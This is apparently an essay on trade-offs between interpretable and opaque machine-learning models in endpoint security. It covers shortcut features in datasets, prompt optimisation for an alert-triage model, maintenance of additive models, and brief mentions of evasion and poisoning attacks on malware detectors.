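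Comparisons with a weak interpretable model can also mislead, by making interpretable models in general look less accurate than they are. *EMBER* tested a ready-made decision tree from Adobe, which wrongly flagged 53% of harmless files. The paper calls it an inappropriate baseline because its training data may have taught it to recognise Windows files instead of malware. Rudin similarly objects to judging all interpretable models by a tree algorithm from 1984.

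Rudin proposes that companies selling opaque models for important decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. An EDR customer could ask its vendor for the same information, with both models tested on the customer's own machines at the same false-positive rate.

### When the shortcuts are gone

A small difference in accuracy between two models may only mean that both rely on the same shortcut. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues trained a nine-node decision tree and a boosted-tree model to recognise traffic from infected computers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares, the malicious items classified correctly and the harmless items classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

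| | Nine-node tree | Boosted trees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 83.6% | 86.4% | 2.8 points |
| Without start time and source port | 58.1% | 74.4% | 16.3 points |

The start time showed when the researchers had recorded the traffic, and the source port reflected how they had set up their virtual machines. Neither should identify an attack on another network. Once the researchers removed both features and retrained the models, the small tree was not much better than guessing.

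Nadeem and colleagues expect shortcuts to make the trade-off smaller in security than in other fields. Their experiment suggests that part of this difference may not be real, because the two models had similar accuracy only while both could use the shortcuts. However, the experiment used only one dataset of network traffic, and a more carefully designed tree might have kept more of its accuracy.

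The small tree was still useful because both faulty features appeared in its branches, where a developer could spot the problem without SHAP. A readable model can be worth training as a check on the data even if a different model does the detecting.

### A readable rule can be a poor reason

CrowdStrike faced a different version of the trade-off when it wrote instructions for its alert-triage model. Khanna and colleagues began with a handwritten prompt that was 62.0% accurate on validation data. An automatic search for the most accurate prompt raised accuracy to about 87.5%, but the prompt it found relied on rules with fixed thresholds, such as classifying a detection as benign if its prevalence was at least 70.

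The researchers rejected that prompt because its reasons didn't help analysts and its rules had too many exceptions. They changed the search so that a second language model also graded each prompt from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including whether it covered enough fields and avoided rigid thresholds. Each prompt's score was its accuracy multiplied by the lowest of its five grades. A prompt with 87.5% accuracy and a lowest grade of 0.3 would score 0.26, while one with 72% accuracy and a lowest grade of 0.9 would score 0.65.

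| Stage | Accuracy, validation |
|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 62.0% |
| Prompt optimised for accuracy alone | about 87.5% |
| Prompt that also had to encourage broad reasoning | 72.0% |
| After self-training | 81.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.7% |

Broader reasoning initially lowered the score by 15.5 points, and two further stages of training made up the loss. The final lead of 0.2 points isn't meaningful, because the last figure comes from checks on only 512 detections, where chance alone can easily shift the result by a point or two. Khanna and colleagues don't report how the threshold prompt performed in the later test week, so concern about its brittleness is reasonable but unconfirmed.

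The rejected instructions were, in one sense, more interpretable. An engineer tuning the detector can read "prevalence of at least 70 means benign", find every alert this rule would close and count the attacks among them. The rule is less useful to an analyst investigating the PowerPoint alert, because it gives them little to investigate beyond the fact that PowerPoint is common. The longer explanation is more useful to the analyst because it describes how Windows started the program, which they can check, but it may not describe what decided the verdict.

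### Computing time, upkeep and disclosure

A readable model provides its explanation along with the score, so it avoids delays like PROVEX's several seconds per event. But building one is difficult, because finding the best short list or points system is a hard computing problem and someone who knows the field has to choose the features. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand.

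Training can be slow too. In *Enhancing Phishing Detection through Feature Importance Analysis and Explainable AI* (2024), explainable boosting took more than 90 times as long to train on a dataset of about 129,000 examples as on one of about 11,000. Hand-built features also take time to extract, which probably explains why the boosted trees in *EXE-Bench* were about seven times slower than MalConv. At 0.14 seconds per file, a million new files would take about 39 hours of processor time.

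Additive models are clearly easier to maintain. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which applies explainable boosting to satellite images of storms, describes editing a model by changing the learned values for part of a feature's range. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) does something similar for ground movement in earthquakes and notes that experts can adjust one function without retraining the whole model. Random forests and XGBoost don't allow this because their trees mix the features.

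An engineer could stop the alert on the deployment script by lowering the contribution of "encoded" from 0.30 to 0.15, which would reduce the script's score to 0.75. But the score of every other encoded command would also fall by 0.15, including an intruder's. Although the edit is easy to read, it is as risky as a broad exclusion, so it needs the same replay on past attacks.

Readable models may also help attackers. An attacker who obtained the script's table of contributions would know that a stolen signing certificate lowers the score below the threshold. Post-hoc explanations can reveal similar information. Nadeem and colleagues describe one attack that used Integrated Gradients to find a few header bytes to change so that malware escaped detection. In another, attackers used SHAP to plant a hidden trigger in a malware detector's training data, with up to three times the success of a simpler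 method.

Rudin replies that if people can cheat a transparent system, its designers probably chose poor measures. A good credit score should improve only when someone becomes more creditworthy. This argument works less well in security, as the stolen certificate example shows, because it holds only for features that an attacker can't change without giving up the attack.

However, keeping a model secret offers limited protection. The attacks in *EXE-Bench* used only the detectors' responses, with at most 500 queries each, but MalConv still resisted them poorly. A sensible compromise is to show detailed explanations to the SOC but not to the machine's user, whose account an intruder may control.

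### Combining readable and opaque models

An EDR product could use a readable model for the common cases and pass the rest to an opaque one. de Mello and colleagues list a combination of explainable boosting and opaque tree models as work in progress but give no results.

Using readable rules to clear the easy items and an opaque model to check the rest won't necessarily shorten the alert queue. Suppose the rules clear 900,000 of a million daily items and the model checks the other 100,000. The easy items probably caused few false alarms before the rules were added. If all 1,000 false alarms came from the difficult items, analysts would still receive 1,000, and they would also miss any attack that the rules had cleared. The opaque model would check far fewer items but would still produce every alert.

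The readable part helps analysts only if it raises alerts as well as clearing items. If it raised 200 of the 1,000 alerts, analysts would have exact reasons for a fifth of their queue. A fair comparison would test the combined model against the opaque model alone, at the same number of false alarms.

Simple rules can also constrain an opaque model. In Canale's triage system, fixed limits on the risk score decided which alerts a language model could close. These limits were easy to read and enforce, even though the model's judgements were hard to interpret.

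Another option is to make part of a neural network readable. Rudin describes networks for recognising birds that compare parts of a photograph with examples learned in training, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and add up the similarities. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. An equivalent for EDR might compare a command with known attacks and known maintenance jobs. This would suit the practitioners who told Mink and colleagues that similar examples would help. Attackers can rewrite commands to avoid detection, however, so the detector would need testing on rewritten commands.

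Nadeem and colleagues suggest using an opaque model as a benchmark while improving a readable one. If, at the same false-positive rate, the opaque model finds attacks that the readable one misses, an engineer can look for a feature that would catch them, such as the decoded text of a command. The opaque model is then needed only for attacks that no readable feature yet captures.
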